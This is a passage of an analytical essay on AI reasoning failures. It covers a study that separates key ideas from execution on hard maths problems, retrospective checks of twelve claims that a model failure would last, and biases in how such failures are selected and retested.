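A more direct test is to diagnose a set of failures, train the models further, and see which failures disappear. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this with hard mathematics problems in *The Missing Primitive*. They separated the key idea behind a solution from the work of carrying it out.

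An old puzzle shows the difference. The solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. The key idea is that every domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners have the same colour, and a solver who sees this only has to count the squares of each colour.

The researchers took 200 problems from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level questions, discarded 18 as unsuitable, and corrected the official answers to 15 of the remaining 182. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a short statement of the key idea behind each solution, and three people with graduate training in mathematics reviewed these statements. Twelve models then tried every problem with and without the statement.

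The checked idea raised the accuracy of all 12, by 18 to 30 percentage points. Xing and colleagues also tried ideas that the models had to find for themselves, and ideas that GPT-5.4 found without seeing the solution. Here are six of the models:

| Model | No hint | Its own idea | Idea from GPT-5.4 | Checked idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 74.2% | not applicable | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.5% | 48.9% | 63.7% | 72.0% |
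| Qwen3.6-27B | 52.7% | 41.2% | 64.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 23.1% | 52.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4% | 17.0% | 42.3% | 56.0% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 13.2% | 10.4% | 19.8% | 32.4% |

When models had to use their own ideas, only GPT-5.4 and, slightly, GPT-5.4 nano improved. The other ten did worse, so splitting the task into two stages does not by itself explain why GPT-5.4's idea helped. In the three models tested with a step-by-step plan from GPT-5.4, the plan raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points, while GPT-5.4's statement of the idea raised it by 12 to 16, so having a plan does not fully explain the benefit either.

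The checked ideas probably give away more than an ordinary hint, because GPT-5.4 wrote them with the solution in view. The researchers found the answer itself in four of them and removed it. Even without the answer, a good idea spares the solver from considering many bad ones, which may be most of the work of solving the problem. A model that succeeds with such a hint has shown that it can carry out the solution, but not that it can find it unaided. By the definitions used for the five sources, its failure without the hint is not a pure elicitation failure, because the hint supplies part of what was missing.

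Xing and colleagues ran the repair test on three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. Together, the models had failed 341 times on the 182 problems. In 294 of those cases, the model had also failed to state the key idea when asked. Giving the model the checked idea fixed exactly half of these 294 failures.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 709 doctoral examination problems with human-written proofs. They also tried two forms of *self-distillation*, in which a copy of the model receives extra information and guides the original as it writes its own solution. The copy received the proof in one form and only the key idea in the other, which they call ABSORB.

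| Training | Repaired, of 147 failures that the hint had rescued | Repaired, of 147 failures that it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on proofs | 30 (20.4%) | 10 (6.8%) |
| Self-distillation with proofs | 31 (21.1%) | 12 (8.2%) |
| ABSORB | 35 (23.8%) | 15 (10.2%) |

(The counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.) Failures that the hint had rescued were two to three times as likely to disappear as the others. With the first two methods, this held for each of the three models. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference after fine-tuning would be about 6 to 21 percentage points. They are not quite independent, because the same problem can appear once for each model.

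This supports the distinction between lacking a whole ability and lacking one part of it. A model that can already carry out the solution has less left to learn, so a little training is more likely to be enough. But the hint is a poor way to predict whether a given failure will be repaired. Predicting repair for every rescued failure and for no others would have been right in 57% of the 294 cases, while predicting that nothing would change would have been right in 86%. The hint is more useful for deciding which failures to work on first.

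Most failures remained, partly because the training was short, at 22 or 23 updates per model. Proofs of other theorems also may not contain the idea that a given problem needs, and finding ideas may be the harder skill to teach. All 12 models recognised the key idea in a finished solution far more often than they found it from the problem alone, and training hardly changed how often the Qwen models could state it unaided. ABSORB raised the 9-billion-weight model's accuracy by 5.5 points but its success at stating the idea by only 1.1 points.

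Calculations from the scores before and after show that fine-tuning repaired 50 of the three models' 341 failures but broke 62 of their 205 correct answers. ABSORB did better, repairing 64 and breaking 43.

Some of this turnover may be due to chance rather than training. Models pick their tokens partly at random, so a model that solves a problem one time in five has a one-in-five chance of solving it on a rerun after a failure, even without training. Xing and colleagues report no second run of the untrained models to show how often this happened. The problems that a hint can rescue are probably closer to the models' limit, so they would also be more likely to be solved by chance. The experiment is good evidence that the hint identifies failures that are close to success, but weaker evidence of how many of them training fixed.

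### Twelve claims that a failure would last

People have made many predictions about what AI systems would be unable to do. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it refers to the suitcase. They chose sentences in which simple word statistics should not reveal the answer. By 2019, models fine-tuned on similar sentences got over 90% right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2023), which Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote, reports this result but doesn't conclude that the models had common sense.

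Yann LeCun, then at Meta, gave a more specific example in a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun said that no text explains this and that no model trained on text would ever learn it, however powerful. Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handled such questions with ease about a year later. GPT-4 could also take in images, so it is an imperfect test of a claim about text. But LeCun seems to have underestimated how much physical knowledge is implicit in ordinary descriptions.

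In *The Economist* that June, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published some nonsense questions that he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 gave a date. Hofstadter took this to show that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Other users found that GPT-3 rejected many such questions once the prompt allowed for nonsense, so part of the failure came from how the model was prompted. Hofstadter was also describing GPT-3 more than predicting how its successors would perform.

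In 2020, the psychologist Gary Marcus published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and later that year he and Davis published another for GPT-3. The blogger Scott Alexander returned to these lists in 2022 and found that newer models could answer many of the questions. Marcus replied that the models still made the same kinds of mistake elsewhere. Many of the listed errors had been temporary, but the lists had not covered the whole problem.

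Alexander also made a bet with a reader called Vitor, who doubted that image generators would soon learn to combine objects correctly. The prompts included an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, and the deadline was June 2025. Alexander claimed victory after three months, but readers disputed whether the pictures met the bet's written terms, and he withdrew the claim. In 2025 he claimed victory again with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

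Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in 2025 as one that people could pass and the models of the time could not, and argued that scaling up existing methods would not be enough. In May 2025, a leading model scored 3.0%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%. The failure has largely disappeared, but this does not refute the foundation's diagnosis, because new methods rather than scaling alone may have produced the gain.

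In 2023 LeCun made a broader argument, which Arbuzov and colleagues describe and dispute. He argued that small errors compound in every long text a model writes, as they do in long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, a text of 10,000 tokens has about a 0.005% chance of being entirely right. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time need to be redesigned. Arbuzov and colleagues reply that only 5–10% of tokens are hard to get right. If only 5% of tokens carry the 0.1% risk and the rest carry none, the chance rises to about 61%. Nothing in the argument requires the error rate to stay the same from one model to the next, either.

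The table adds five claims from the research literature.

| Claimant | Failure | Alleged source | Outcome by October 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012 | Pronouns that require common sense | Word statistics lack the knowledge | Gone by 2019 | Fine-tuned models scored over 90% |
| Ricci and colleagues, 2018 | Same–different judgments by small convolutional networks | The network cannot represent the relation | Claim refuted | Gupta and colleagues trained the same designs to do it |
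| Marcus, 2020 | Simple questions about the world | Predicting text does not give understanding | Mixed | Many listed errors disappeared, but similar ones remained |
| LeCun, January 2022 | An object on a moving table | Text lacks the information | Gone | GPT-4 answered such questions |
| Hofstadter, June 2022 | Nonsense questions | The model understands nothing | Largely gone on the published kind | A different prompt already helped GPT-3 |
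| Vitor, June 2022 | Combining objects in pictures | No grasp of how parts combine | Gone for the prompts in the bet | GPT-4o's pictures in 2025 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022 | Long serial tasks in one forward pass | Fixed depth | Holds, if a standard conjecture is true | A proof, and tests that erased the written steps |
| McKenzie and colleagues, 2023 | Prompt injection | Training does not mark who wrote what | Still present | Shapira and colleagues' agents in 2026 |
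| McCoy and colleagues, 2023 | Lower accuracy when the right answer is an unlikely text | The training objective | Weaker but present in 2024 | Their tests of o1 |
| LeCun, 2023 | Errors in long texts | Mistakes compound at every token | Not borne out as a fixed limit | GPT-5 added over 2,000 numbers in one turn |
| Shojaee and colleagues, 2025 | Long puzzles | Possible "fundamental barriers" to reasoning | Disputed | Slips in execution explain part of the collapse |
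| ARC Prize Foundation, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Existing methods will not scale far enough | Largely gone | 3.0% in May 2025 and 95.0% in OpenAI's 2026 table |

The three claims that have held up best each describe a mechanism and imply what would remove the failure. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal's limit disappears if the model is allowed to write out steps, and prompt injection should become rarer if models learn to use reliable marks of authorship. Several of the failed claims started from a striking mistake and inferred that something was missing from the text or the network. Claims of an information limit are especially easy to get wrong, because a large body of text can contain a fact that nobody states outright.

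This pattern suggests that the reason behind a claim matters more than how strange the mistake looks. But twelve claims picked with hindsight can't establish that. The claims that held are also recent, and two of them could still fail with the next change in training.

### Selected failures and targeted fixes

Song and colleagues note that research on reasoning failures typically begins with simple tests that expose a glaring mistake and then moves to larger studies. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it biases any record of how quickly they disappear.

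Suppose a critic asks a model 100 questions, each of which it answers correctly 90% of the time. About ten answers will be wrong, and the critic publishes those ten questions. If the same model is asked them again, it will get about nine right. A new model that is no better will therefore seem to have fixed nearly all of the failures.

Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize looked for failures in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, so some tasks might have exploited quirks of those models. To guard against this, the organisers also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. A failure that appears in models nobody used to find it is more likely to have a general cause.

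Publishing a failure can also change the outcome, because the answer to a famous question enters the training data. A developer may also train on it deliberately, as seems to have happened with the number of r's in "strawberry". *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that when training data are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has learned a general method or retrieved an answer. LeCun's table example has the same problem, because discussions of his claim explain what happens to the object.

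Arbuzov and colleagues observe that a targeted fix usually removes one type of error and leaves the others. For example, a program that runs a model's arithmetic won't correct a misreading of the question. The model's score improves, but a critic can still compile a new list of failures from the mistakes that remain.

To find out how much has changed, a tester needs unpublished variants of the original question. For LeCun's example, she could first ask about a lamp on a trolley instead of an object on a table. Then she could test the same knowledge in another form, such as by asking where a cup ends up if someone jerks away the tray it is on. If a model succeeds only on the original, that suggests memorisation, while success on all of them is good evidence of a more general ability.

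The tester should also check that people and older models find the variants about as hard as the original, because a lower score on harder variants does not show that the model memorised the original. She should choose the variants before she sees any answers. A critic who keeps inventing new ones until the model fails will always find a failure. Repeatedly changing the prompt will often produce a success for the same reason.

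The table does not give a reliable base rate. Counting ARC-AGI-2 and the nonsense questions, the failure disappeared or the claim was refuted in six of the 12 cases. Even if these were a random sample of all such claims, the true share could be anywhere between about 21% and 79%. They are not a random sample, because people retell predictions that went badly wrong, and nobody keeps a list of the unremarkable failures that disappeared with the next model or remained.

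The record shows that a failure can disappear soon after a well-informed person has called it lasting, and that a correct diagnosis can remain useful through several changes of model. A usable base rate would require a list of failures drawn up before anyone knew the outcome, each with a diagnosis, a fixed retest date and unpublished variants. Even then, the rate would apply only to similar failures over a similar period. For example, a 50% chance of disappearing within three years would be a poor guide to a failure that has been proved to be lasting, or to one that nobody has yet tried to fix.
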